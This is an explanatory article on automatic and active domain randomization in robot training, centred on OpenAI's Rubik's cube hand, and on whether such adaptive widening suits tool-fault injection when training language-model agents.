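# Automatic domain randomization and the adaptive widening of tool faults in agent training

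## What is domain randomization, and why widen it automatically?

Domain randomization trains a machine-learning system under conditions drawn at random from a chosen range, so that the real conditions are likely to fall within that range. Roboticists use it to train robots in simulation before running them in the physical world. Automatic domain randomization (ADR), a later version, widens or narrows the ranges according to the system's measured performance. OpenAI introduced ADR in 2019 and used it to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Researchers have since applied domain randomization to language-model agents, which work by calling software tools and have to cope when those tools fail. It is less clear whether ADR also suits tool failures.

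### Reinforcement learning and the reality gap

Reinforcement learning can train both robots and language-model agents by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. In current systems, the policy is a neural network whose weights change during training. A rollout is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and its return is the sum R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of its rewards, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and can make later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return.

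Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm in this way to push a puck across a table. The reward was 0 at each step when the puck was within 7 centimeters of its target and −1 otherwise. Learning the task took about 100 million steps. At 25 actions a second, a real arm would have needed about 46 days of uninterrupted pushing, and the half-trained policy could have caused collisions during that time. A cluster of 100 processor cores simulated the same practice in about eight hours.

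A simulator only approximates the real world. Roboticists call the mismatch the reality gap, and in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) trace it to physical effects that the simulator leaves out, badly estimated parameters and numerical approximation. For example, simulators often have too little friction, so a policy can learn motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving. Policies also learn to exploit quirks of the simulator that no real machine shares.

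Domain randomization leaves the simulator inexact and treats the uncertain quantities as random variables. Let ξ be a set of conditions (friction, mass, delay and so on) and J(θ, ξ) the expected return of a policy with weights θ under those conditions. Ordinary training maximizes J(θ, ξ) at one best guess of ξ, while domain randomization maximizes its average over values of ξ drawn from a distribution p(ξ).

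Peng and colleagues randomized 95 quantities, most of them redrawn at the start of each rollout. The puck's friction coefficient ranged from 0.1 to 5 and its mass from 0.1 to 0.4 kilograms; the real puck weighed about 0.2. To imitate a slow controller, they added a random delay, averaging between 1 and 8 milliseconds, to the normal 40 milliseconds between actions. The policy then ran on the real arm with no further training and brought the puck to its target in 89% of 28 trials. Although the samples were small, success fell sharply when they retrained the policy with less randomization, to 48% with the puck's friction held fixed and to 29% with the delay held fixed. A simpler network trained without randomization failed all ten of its trials.

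Part of the benefit came from memory. The best policy used a recurrent network, which keeps a summary of past steps, so it could infer from the puck's movement how slippery the table was and adjust its pushing. A network without memory, trained on the same ranges, succeeded in 67% of 12 trials. Such a network can only learn one way of pushing that works tolerably under all the conditions.

### Fixed, adaptive and adversarial randomization

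Peng and colleagues chose their ranges beforehand and did not change them, an approach called fixed randomization (Muratore and colleagues call it static). Adaptive randomization changes the distribution during training, often to bring the simulator closer to measurements from the real robot. In adversarial randomization, an opponent chooses the disturbances. In one design, a second agent learns to push the robot's body at set points while the first learns to do its task despite the pushes. Training against such an opponent can produce very robust policies, but Muratore and colleagues point out that, unless the opponent's power is limited, it can always create situations in which the learner cannot win and so never learns the task.

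ADR is unusual among adaptive methods because it adjusts its ranges using only performance in simulation. Muratore and colleagues considered such methods generally less effective than those that use real-world data. They also noted OpenAI's Rubik's cube result, which came from a policy trained entirely in simulation.

### The trouble with choosing a range by hand

Someone has to choose a fixed range, and it can be too narrow or too wide. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges for TOCABI, a full-sized walking robot. The narrow set varied the friction coefficient from 0.8 to 1.2 and the communication delay from 0 to 5 milliseconds. The wide set varied friction from 0.4 to 1.6 and delay from 0 to 15 milliseconds. A reference set lay between them, with delays of up to 10 milliseconds. The policies learned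 to walk in one simulator and then had to follow a commanded forward speed in another, which stood in for an unfamiliar world. The typical error was 0.345 meters per second after narrow training, 0.265 after wide training and 0.201 with the reference ranges. The choice of range made little difference to sideways walking and turning.

A narrow range fails because the new conditions differ from any in training. With a wide range, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy that must cope with very different physics may settle on actions that are safe everywhere, and so move cautiously even on an ordinary robot. Improbable combinations of settings can also teach it the wrong regularities. Muratore and colleagues add that learning fails altogether with enough noise.

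The pattern is less clear in other tasks than in TOCABI's walk. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) reports that, across four range widths, transfer did not improve steadily as the range widened. Broad ranges that overlapped the test conditions did not consistently beat narrower ones, and on a finger-spinning task a narrow range did well even though the test conditions lay outside it. Choosing a range that includes real conditions is a sensible aim, but it does not guarantee a good policy, and some policies do well without it.

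One remedy is to search for the range automatically. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, started from default ranges, trained a policy, measured its performance in a second simulator, adjusted the ranges and repeated. The resulting policies outperformed those from the defaults by 102% on average for a simulated hopping robot and by 80% for a walking one. Nobody had tuned the defaults, so manual tuning would probably have closed some of that gap. The search also requires a separate training run and a test in the target environment for every candidate range.

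Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, proposed letting the range grow with the policy's skill. Their earlier work, in which the same kind of hand turned a plain block, had used fixed ranges and required many rounds of adjusting the simulator and checking the robot. They argued that this tuning gets harder and less intuitive with each quantity added. Automatic domain randomization (ADR) starts with a single simulated environment calibrated to the physical robot. It then widens the ranges using a performance gate, a rule that changes a range only when measured performance passes a set threshold.

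Akkaya and colleagues expected two gains from widening the ranges automatically. Learning should be easier, because the policy is trained on one environment before others are added, and nobody should have to guess the final width of each range. The second gain is only partial, since an engineer still chooses which quantities to vary and what level of performance is good enough. The gate also doesn't test performance in the real world, so a range can grow very wide without including the effect that makes the robot fail.

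### Agents that call tools

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to software tools, such as a booking service, a file system or a search engine. The model writes a request with a tool's name and arguments. The tool runs, and its reply is added to the text the model reads next. The model then either calls another tool or answers the user. In reinforcement-learning terms, the language model is the policy and a tool call is an action. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the reward is commonly assigned. A verifier, which may itself be a model, inspects the finished task and gives the whole rollout a single score. For a travel-booking agent, the verifier might check whether the database now holds the right booking.

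Agents usually train and are tested with tools that answer promptly and correctly, but deployed tools do not always do so. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares this problem to the reality gap. Across 21 models, errors while a tool was running cut accuracy by roughly 30%, whereas typos and rewordings cut it by less than 5%. Researchers reproduce such errors through fault injection, deliberately making a tool fail, respond late or return wrong data.

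Two of the quantities involved, fault rate and latency, are plain numbers. The fault rate is the probability that the injector makes a given call fail. At a rate of 10%, an agent that needs seven calls will meet at least one fault in about 52% of its rollouts (1 − 0.9⁷). Zhou and colleagues wanted every model to face the same test, so in their runtime trials the first call always fails. Latency is the time a tool takes to reply. Zhou and colleagues cite LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, where a default setting puts no limit on the wait, so one slow tool can leave an agent waiting indefinitely.

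Faults also differ in kind. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classifies each fault as explicit (the tool reports an error) or silent (the tool returns well-formed but wrong data), and as transient (it may clear when the agent retries the call) or persistent (it lasts for the whole rollout).

| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | A server behind the tool fails for a moment (HTTP error 502) | The provider has withdrawn the tool (HTTP error 410) |
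| **Silent** | A stock count comes back negative once and correct on the second call | The stock count comes back negative on every call |

The right response depends on the cell. An agent should retry after a transient fault, but after a persistent one it should switch to another tool or, if there is none, stop and report the failure. Agents often get this wrong. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes agents that hit a permanent access-denied error and retried until they ran out of turns.

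Silent faults are also hard to notice. In an early study, *Tools Fail* (2024), language models often accepted wrong answers from a deliberately broken calculator. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared silent faults with visible errors by injecting one fault into each of many multi-step tasks. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The lower figure somewhat overstates how well the agents detected silent faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault.

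### Learning from a group of rollouts

The usual training method for these agents limits how harsh the faults can be. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) explains that GRPO is attractive because this comparison replaces the separate network that an older method used to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. Each attempt, or rollout, with reward r receives an advantage of (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes a rollout's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25, so each success has an advantage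 of about 1.73 and each failure has about −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group contributes nothing to learning, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves.

As a rough estimate, an agent that succeeds half the time will produce a group of eight rollouts with identical outcomes less than 1% of the time. If faults push its success rate down to 5%, about 66% of its groups contain no success and provide no learning signal. If faults are so mild that it succeeds 95% of the time, the same share of groups provides no signal because every rollout succeeds. A fault range that adjusts to the agent's skill is therefore attractive here for much the same reason as in robotics.

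But a gate can widen a range only if there are values just beyond its current limit. Friction is continuous, so a range that ends at 1.2 can be extended to 1.25. The fault rate and latency are also numbers, although a call fails abruptly once its latency passes a time limit. Kinds of failure are discrete. There is no midpoint between a server that is briefly down and a tool that no longer exists, and it is not obvious whether a false stock count is milder or worse than either. It is therefore unclear whether a rule built for quantities like friction can work on kinds of failure.

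## How did OpenAI's robot hand widen its own training ranges?

Akkaya and colleagues designed ADR for settings that a single number can describe, such as friction, mass or delay. They tried it on two tasks with the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand. In block reorientation, the hand turned a block to match a target orientation and then received a new target. In the Rubik's cube task, each goal was either a rotation, which turned the cube's top face by a quarter-turn, or a flip, which brought a different face to the top. A rollout ended when the hand reached 50 goals in a row, dropped the object or took too long over one goal. The policy's score was the number of goals reached.

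### The widening rule

The simulator has d settings, λ₁ to λ_d. Each setting λᵢ has a lower boundary φᵢᴸ and an upper boundary φᵢᴴ, and the simulator draws the setting's value uniformly between them. At the start of policy training, both boundaries equal the setting's calibrated value, so every range has zero width.

From then on, about half the rollouts are ordinary training, with every setting drawn from its range. The other half are boundary tests, which work as follows:

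1. Choose one setting at random, and toss a coin to choose its lower or upper boundary.
2. Fix the setting at that boundary and draw all the others from their ranges. This step is boundary sampling.
3. Run the policy and store its score in a buffer that serves that boundary alone.
4. Once the buffer holds 240 scores, average them and empty the buffer.
5. If the average is at least 20 (the upper threshold, t_H), move the boundary outward by 0.02 (the step size, Δ). If it is at most 10 (the lower threshold, t_L), move it inward by 0.02. Otherwise leave it where it is.

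The policy also learns from the boundary tests, so the tests take little data away from training. Each boundary has its own buffer, so a range can grow at one end while the other end stays fixed.

"Outward" means up at an upper boundary and down at a lower one. Akkaya and colleagues' pseudocode uses the same line for both, φᵢ ← φᵢ + Δ. Read literally, that line would raise a lower boundary after a good score and shrink the range, which is the opposite of what they describe. Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) adapted ADR to a different robot hand in *DeXtreme* and wrote out the subtraction explicitly.

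Suppose the upper boundary for the cube's sliding friction is at λ = 0.30. The simulator multiplies the calibrated friction by e^λ, so this boundary allows friction up to 35% above the calibrated value. If the first 240 tests at the boundary average 23 goals, which is above the upper threshold, the boundary moves to 0.32, or 38% above the calibrated value. If the next 240 average 14, which is between the two thresholds, the boundary stays where it is. If the 240 after that average 9, which is below the lower threshold, it moves back to 0.30. The policy has not necessarily become worse at handling friction, because the other settings also vary during each test, and the test becomes harder if their ranges have grown in the meantime. The published algorithm includes this narrowing step, although Irpan (2019), a robotics researcher who reviewed the project on his blog, wrote that ADR never narrows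 its ranges.

Each step is small. A step of 0.02 changes the simulated cube's size by only 0.3%. By the end of training, the cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimeters, around a calibrated value of 5.7. If the step size was constant, the upper boundary must have moved outward about 49 more times than inward, which took at least 11,700 tests. A policy can also pass well before it masters the task, since one that averages 20 goals out of a possible 50 still drops the object or gets stuck in many of its rollouts.

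### Measuring the amount of randomization

Akkaya and colleagues summarized the widths of all the ranges in one number, the ADR entropy:

H = (1/d) Σᵢ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ)

The entropy uses the natural logarithm and is measured in nats per dimension. A range of width 0.2 has a log width of −1.61 and a range of width 0.4 has −0.92, so doubling a range adds 0.69 to its log width. The entropy is the average of the log widths, so doubling one range out of twenty raises it by only 0.035, while doubling all twenty raises it by 0.69. A negative entropy means the typical width is below 1. At the start, when the widths are zero, the entropy is minus infinity.

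The number depends on the units of each setting, and doubling an easy range raises it as much as doubling a hard one. Handa and colleagues therefore treat it as a rough proxy for the amount of randomization and warn that it does not directly measure difficulty.

### Automatic against hand-tuned ranges

The main comparison used block reorientation, which takes less compute to train than the Rubik's cube. Akkaya and colleagues trained one policy with the fixed ranges they had tuned by hand in 2018 and others with ADR. They gave each policy 500 trials in simulation and ten on the real hand. The simulated trials drew their conditions from the hand-tuned ranges, which favored the policy that had trained on them.

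| Policy | Training time | ADR entropy | Mean goals, simulation | Mean goals, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges | 13.8 days | at most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, early | 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, middle | 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, late | 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, long run (XL) | extended | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, longest run (XXL) | extended | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

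The fairest comparison is between the hand-tuned policy and the late ADR policy, because they had the same training time, network and learning settings. They scored almost equally in simulation, but on the real hand the ADR policy reached about five times as many goals, a gap the simulated scores didn't predict.

Part of the explanation is that nobody had retuned the hand-tuned ranges after the hand and its surroundings changed. In 2018, a policy trained on those ranges averaged 18.8 goals on the real hand. When the team ran the same policy again in 2019, after the changes, it averaged 4.0. The comparison is therefore good evidence that ADR saves retuning, but weaker evidence that it beats ranges an engineer has just tuned carefully. Only the longest ADR run clearly outperformed the 2018 result.

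Transfer to the real hand improved as the entropy grew, but the early, middle and late policies are snapshots of a single run, so each had also trained for longer than the one before. The middle snapshot already had wider ranges than the hand-tuned policy and did about as well. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from wider ranges rather than longer training.

Akkaya and colleagues also used ADR to train the vision networks that estimated the cube's position from camera images. ADR widened a range when the estimates met set error targets on more than 70% of images and narrowed it when they did so on fewer than 30%. Automatic widening helped only slightly. On real images of the Rubik's cube, the typical error in orientation was 7.8 degrees with hand-tuned ranges and 7.5 with ADR, after about the same training time. Having some randomization mattered far more, since a network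 trained without any had an error of 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 on real ones.

### Is it the gradual widening that helps?

Akkaya and colleagues tested whether a new policy could be trained from the beginning on a good set of ranges that ADR had already found. They took the ranges from four points in the ADR runs (small, medium, large and XL) and trained a fresh policy on each fixed set. For comparison, they started a new ADR run from zero width. They gave every policy the same amount of training time and measured its progress in simulation on the hand-tuned ranges.

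The ADR run reached a high score much sooner than any of the others, and policies trained on wider fixed ranges learned more slowly. Akkaya and colleagues suspected that with a hard enough task and wide enough ranges, a new policy would never learn, because it would succeed too rarely to get a useful signal. A language-model agent faces the same difficulty when every rollout in its group fails. The experiment supports gradual widening as a faster way to learn, but it ran entirely in simulation, so it didn't test whether the final policy transfers better to a real robot.

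Later work with a four-legged robot supports their suspicion. In *HORIZON*, Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy from the start on very wide ranges of motor strength, payload, pushes and other physical conditions. Its rollouts stayed short and unreliable, while a policy trained on the same conditions in stages learned to walk under many of them.

### The Rubik's cube results

For the Rubik's cube, a conventional program called Kociemba's algorithm computed which faces to turn, and the neural network controlled the fingers to turn them. Akkaya and colleagues started each trial with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, using the same randomly generated sequence every time. Scrambling the cube this way is as hard for the hand as solving it, and the staff didn't have to scramble the cube correctly before each trial. The full sequence had 26 rotations and 17 flips, for a total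 of 43 goals.

After two weeks of training, the policy with hand-tuned ranges averaged 1.8 goals and a comparable ADR policy averaged 3.8. Neither got halfway through the sequence in any of its ten trials. The successes came from much longer ADR runs. The XL policy averaged 17.8 goals and completed the sequence once. The XXL policy averaged 26.8, got at least halfway in six of its ten trials and finished in two, and another trial ended at 42 goals, one short. OpenAI's announced success rates of 60% for half the sequence and 20% for all of it come from these XXL trials. With so few trials, the true rate for the full sequence could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

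The results of the long runs are also hard to credit to ADR alone. The runs lasted for months and gave the policy roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. During that time the team improved the simulator, revised ADR and changed the network's design, copying the old policy's behavior into each new network to preserve its skill. In the matched two-week comparison, ADR's advantage was about two goals.

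### Adaptation during a rollout

Akkaya and colleagues hypothesized that wide ranges help because a network of limited size cannot memorize a separate solution for every environment if the environments vary enough. If the network has a memory, it may instead learn to work out, during each rollout, what kind of environment it is in. They called this emergent meta-learning, and control engineers call the same ability online system identification. The network's weights stay fixed while it adapts, and only the contents of its memory change.

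They looked for it first by timing 10,000 simulated rollouts in which the hand only had to flip the cube. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later flips settled at about 4. To make sure that the speed-up did not come from difficult environments dropping out, they timed only the rollouts that reached 50 flips. After the tenth and thirtieth flips they disturbed the policy in one of several ways:

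- **Erasing its memory.** The next flip took longer, although the physics had not changed, and the policy then regained its speed.
- **Redrawing the physical settings.** The policy slowed down in the same way and was more likely to fail than after losing its memory, probably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics.
- **Disabling a random joint.** Failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the policy never did quite as well as in rollouts where the joint had been broken from the beginning.

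Only part of the early slowness comes from a lack of information. The hand lost less time when its memory was erased mid-rollout than it had on the first flip, because by then it was already holding the cube well.

In a second test, Akkaya and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was close to chance at the start of a rollout but rose above 80% within seconds. Accuracy for the cube's mass reached only 50 to 60% in some cases, perhaps because mass matters less for turning a face. They also compared four block policies 4.8 seconds into a rollout. Accuracy for the block's size rose with the policy's ADR entropy, from 68% at the lowest entropy to 75%, 79% and 83%.

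These tests are strong evidence that the policy learns about its surroundings while it acts. They are weaker evidence that automatic widening is the cause, because the policies with higher entropy had again trained for longer and the comparison included only ADR policies. The recurrent network that Peng and colleagues trained to push a puck also seemed to adapt in this way, even though its ranges were fixed.

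### The public criticism

OpenAI titled its announcement "Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand", and much of the criticism was about the word "solving". Gary Marcus, then head of Robust AI, called the announcement misleading. According to Design News, his main complaint was that the hand relied on an existing algorithm to solve the cube and had not worked out the solution itself.

Last Week in AI's *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* replied that both the paper and the announcement say so openly. Other commentators argued that choosing the moves is the easy part. The Next Web said it is easier to build a Rubik's cube solver than a hand that doesn't drop things. In MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*, the roboticist Dmitry Berenson said that turning the parts of the cube is much harder than turning a whole cube. Irpan agreed that the solver did not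 make the manipulation any easier, but objected that OpenAI's video never mentions the solver, so many viewers would get the wrong idea. On the science, the defenders have the stronger argument, since ADR had no part in choosing the moves and the experiments do not depend on how the moves were chosen.

Marcus also objected to the 20% success rate on the hardest scrambles. Akkaya and colleagues had stated this figure in their announcement, adding that if the hand drops the cube, someone can put it back and the hand can carry on. They note in their paper that only about three arrangements of the cube need as many as 26 quarter-turns, so nearly every real solution would be shorter than the test sequence. The test was therefore severe, but the hand was still unreliable, failing in four trials out of ten even with the shorter target of 22 goals.

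Irpan was more troubled by the sensors. In the trials behind the 60% figure, electronics inside the cube reported the angle of each face over Bluetooth, and he could not find this in OpenAI's announcement. When cameras had to supply the face angles as well, the best policy got halfway in 20% of its trials and never finished. The paper reports both results. Akkaya and colleagues used the electronic cube so that errors in vision would not obscure how well the policy controlled the fingers, which is reasonable for studying control. But someone who read only the 60% figure would overestimate what the complete system could do with an ordinary cube.

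Irpan's most important criticism for ADR concerned the simulator. Before the main experiments, the team had added tendons and pulleys to the simulated hand and calibrated its joints against the real one. On a simplified cube, these changes raised the average from 4.8 face rotations to 14.3. Irpan concluded that careful simulation had contributed more to the project than better randomization. For example, he said, if a simulator has no magnetism, varying the friction or mass of two magnets will never teach a policy how they behave.

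The block experiment partly answers this, because the hand-tuned and ADR policies trained in the same improved simulator and still transferred very differently. Akkaya and colleagues also tried to imitate effects that the simulator lacked by mixing the policy's actions with those of a small neural network whose weights they redrew at random for every rollout. ADR controlled how much influence this network had. Random networks worked better than opponents trained to make the policy fail, and the team attributed this to the random networks' greater variety. Irpan's point still holds in a weaker form, because ADR started from a simulator that was already quite accurate, and no experiment tested how well it would have done from a poor one.

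### What later robotics kept and changed

Handa and colleagues at NVIDIA repeated the block reorientation task with the Allegro Hand, which has four fingers and costs about a tenth as much as OpenAI's hand. Their simulator ran 16,384 environments at once on each of eight graphics processors, and training took two and a half days. They kept the main parts of ADR (uniform ranges, boundary tests, two thresholds) and reserved 40% of the environments for the boundary tests. The upper threshold was again 20 goals, but the lower one was 5.

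They made several changes. Most ranges began with some width, based on calibration or an informed guess. Each setting had its own step size, which required more tuning by hand but made training steadier. The buffer for each boundary held the latest 256 scores and emptied only when the boundary moved, whereas OpenAI's emptied after every decision. ADR tests one extreme at a time and ignores how settings interact, so its results can depend on which range happens to widen first. Partly to reduce this problem, each processor ran its own copy of ADR.

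| Setting | Starting range | Final range |
|---|---|---|
| Cube friction (multiple of the normal value) | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 1.60 |
| Joint stiffness (multiple of the normal value) | 0.3 to 3.0 | 0.3 to 3.52 |
| Chance that a reading of the cube's position arrives late | 0 to 5% | 0 to 47% |
| Chance that an action arrives late | 0 to 5% | 0 to 31% |
| Fixed delay before actions (time steps) | 0 | 0 to 1.5 |

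The two probabilities are the closest robotic equivalent to the fault rate of a software tool, and ADR widened them a long way. A simulator can only delay an action by a whole number of steps, so for the fixed delay, Handa and colleagues let the boundary move continuously, added a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to each sampled value and rounded the result. With the boundary at 1.2, for example, a boundary test has a delay of one step 80% of the time and two steps 20%. The method works because two steps of delay are clearly worse than one.

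On the real hand, OpenAI's best ADR policy averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 goals in three sets of ten trials on different days. The policy with hand-tuned ranges averaged 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0. The ADR policy did better in every set, but it had trained for almost twice as long, and individual trials varied greatly (from 1 goal to 112 within one set). Policies that differed only in their random starting point also performed quite differently on the real hand, so wide ranges evidently allow many policies that seem equally good in simulation.

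Researchers were still using ADR on this task in October 2026. *EigenDEXplore* (Gupta, Lum and colleagues, 2026) changed how the policy explores during training by adding random movements in which the fingers move together as they do in human hands. ADR widened the ranges earlier with this method than with ordinary exploration, so how quickly the ranges grow depends on the learning method as well as on the gate. At the same level of randomization (an entropy of −0.5), the new method averaged 12.3 goals, compared with 8.8 for ordinary exploration.

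Other robotics projects widen their conditions without measuring performance at every step. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts widening all the ranges on a fixed schedule once the policy's success rate is high enough. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) uses a schedule with no performance gate, in which gravity rises from zero to normal strength over the first 130,000 steps and random pushes then grow until step 170,000. A schedule like this is simpler and needs no boundary tests, but it continues even if the policy has fallen behind.

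Bai and colleagues instead set a stricter test for widening a range. They try a wider range temporarily and accept it only if the robot stays up for at least 85% of a full rollout, follows its commands closely and still walks almost as well as before under the conditions it had already mastered. If the robot fails any part of the test, they restore the policy's earlier weights and later try a smaller increase. ADR, by contrast, narrows the range and leaves the policy as it is.

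Across 1,509 attempts to widen the range, Bai and colleagues found that checking the policy on old conditions helped predict whether the range would keep growing. When the policy passed every test, its range grew over the next few attempts 86% of the time, compared with 56% when it coped with the new conditions but had become worse at the old ones. A policy can therefore score well at the edge of its range after losing an earlier skill, and ADR has no separate test for that loss.

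In simulated trials that pushed seven groups of physical conditions beyond their normal limits at once, the best version of HORIZON succeeded 36.8% of the time, compared with 14.7% for a baseline that Bai and colleagues label "ADR". They describe the baseline as adaptive widening, but the paper they cite for it is about Active Domain Randomization, a different method in which a learned sampler chooses the training conditions. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that HORIZON outperforms OpenAI's algorithm.

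## Can the choice of training conditions be learned?

OpenAI's ADR widens a range by a fixed rule, while other methods learn which conditions to sample. One of these is Active Domain Randomization, which Bai and colleagues cited for their baseline. Its inventors also call it ADR, but it works quite differently.

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, began by asking whether all the conditions in a range are equally useful for training. They used a simulated lunar lander whose main engine normally has a strength of 13, and varied it from 8 to 20. Landing is harder with a weak engine. An agent that trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range than one that trained evenly on all of it. Every agent they trained could land with an engine stronger than 12, so uniform sampling used two-thirds of its rollouts on conditions that needed little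 practice.

Engineers rarely know beforehand which conditions are hard, especially when many settings interact. Mehta and colleagues therefore trained a sampler to find them.

### A reward for unusual behavior

The sampler is a set of small neural networks called particles (10 for the lander, 15 for the other tasks). Training repeats four steps:

1. Each particle proposes a set of conditions ξ.
2. The agent makes one rollout under those conditions and another in a reference environment, which is the same simulator with its default settings.
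3. A discriminator, a network that learns to tell the two kinds of rollout apart, examines each step of the randomized rollout. It estimates the probability that the step came from a randomized environment. If D is the average estimate, the particle's reward is log D.
4. The agent learns from the randomized rollouts using the ordinary task reward. The particles learn from their own rewards, and the discriminator learns from both kinds of rollout.

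If the discriminator cannot tell the rollouts apart, D is about 0.5 and the reward is −0.69. If it classifies a rollout correctly with 90% confidence, the reward rises to −0.11. A particle therefore gets a higher reward for conditions that change the agent's usual behavior, and Mehta and colleagues use that change as a stand-in for difficulty. As the agent masters a condition, its rollouts there become more like the reference rollouts, so the reward falls and the particles move to other conditions.

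The particles also have to stay apart, or they might all settle on one hard condition. Their update rule, Stein variational policy gradient, changes the weights wᵢ of particle i as follows:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + (ε/N) Σⱼ [k(wⱼ, wᵢ) ∇J(wⱼ) + α ∇k(wⱼ, wᵢ)]

Here N is the number of particles, J is a particle's expected reward, k measures how similar two particles are, and ε sets the step size. The term with ∇J moves particles toward higher rewards, and similar particles share gradients. The term with ∇k pushes similar particles apart, and α sets how strongly.

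### Results in simulation and on real robots

With the lander, sampling stayed roughly uniform for the first 650,000 of a million training steps. It then shifted to strong engines, which the agent had begun to handle poorly. By step 800,000 the agent had learned to handle those, and the sampling shifted to weak engines. The final policy did nearly as well as one trained on the handpicked range of 8 to 11, while the policy from uniform sampling still failed with weak engines.

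In another simulated task, an arm pushed a puck whose friction and damping varied between 67% and 100% of their normal values. The puck kept sliding after a push in only a quarter of these conditions, and the sampler concentrated on the hardest of them. Mehta and colleagues tested the policies at 50% to 67% of the normal values, below the training range. Active Domain Randomization beat uniform sampling in all but one region of the test conditions. It also did better on a reaching task with eight randomized settings, where the test arm was so weak that it could drop and not be able to lift itself back up.

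The real-robot trials used five policies from each method, run on small robot arms without further training. Each policy attempted 25 goals at each setting of motor torque or puck friction, for a total of 125 attempts per method at each setting. Active Domain Randomization performed at least as well as uniform sampling, and its results varied less.

Uniform sampling often produced inconsistent policies. On the pushing task, agents lost skills they had learned earlier, and on the reaching task, identical training runs gave very different results. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to the constant mixture of easy and hard conditions, which can cause agents to learn a behavior and then lose it. Five runs per method are few for measuring variability, but Raparthy, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization*, saw the same instability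 in four new runs, even under default conditions. They also found that Active Domain Randomization varied more between runs than their later sampler.

Most of the comparisons used deliberately hard conditions, which favored the learned sampler because it concentrates training on such conditions. The sampler might help less with a robot that mostly meets ordinary conditions. When Mehta and colleagues used a finished sampler to train a new lander agent, the agent coped better with varied engines than the original agent had, but it took longer to learn to land with the normal engine.

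### Moving a boundary or moving the density

ADR samples evenly between two boundaries and moves the boundaries. Active Domain Randomization keeps the range fixed and changes how often it samples each value.

Suppose a tool's fault rate can vary from 0 to 30%. Under uniform sampling, a third of rollouts have a rate above 20%. A method that changes the sampling density within this range could raise that share to 80%, but it would never sample a rate of 31%. ADR could widen the range past 31%, but milder rates would then come up less often. Doubling the width of the range halves the share of ordinary rollouts that fall in the old part.

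A fixed outer range can also include conditions that no agent could handle. Mehta and colleagues first let the lander's engine strength vary from 6 to 20. Below about 8, the lander almost always hit the ground too fast, whatever the agent did. Those crashes looked very different from reference landings, so the particles concentrated in that part of the range and the agent learned a useless policy. Raising the lower limit to 8 solved the problem. Mehta and colleagues count the lopsided sampling as a benefit, because they could see from it where the range was wrong before they tried a policy on a robot, but a person still had to notice and correct the error. ADR's performance gate should stop a boundary before it gets far into such a region, because the agent's scores there would be too low.

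Raparthy and colleagues replaced the discriminator's reward with one based on the extra time the agent needs under randomized conditions. One copy of the agent sets a goal by reaching it in the reference environment in t₁ steps. A second copy then takes t₂ steps to reach the same goal under randomized conditions, and the sampler receives a reward of 0.2 × max(0, t₂ − t₁). If the copies take 10 and 30 steps, the reward is 4. If the second copy hasn't reached the goal by the 100-step limit, the reward is 18, so impossible conditions still produce the highest reward. It is encouraging that the sampler in their pushing experiment nevertheless avoided friction values that made the simulation unstable, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

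A sampler can also move the density and still use success as its signal. Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, introduced GoFlow, which learns a density p(ξ) that maximizes

E[J] + αH(p) − βD(p_old ‖ p)

The three terms favor conditions in which the policy earns a high return J, a wide spread of conditions (measured by the density's entropy H), and gradual change from the previous density. The density can take almost any shape, whereas ADR's ranges always form a box. If a robot can carry a heavy load or manage with weak motors, but not both at once, a box that includes both heavy loads and weak motors also includes the impossible combination.

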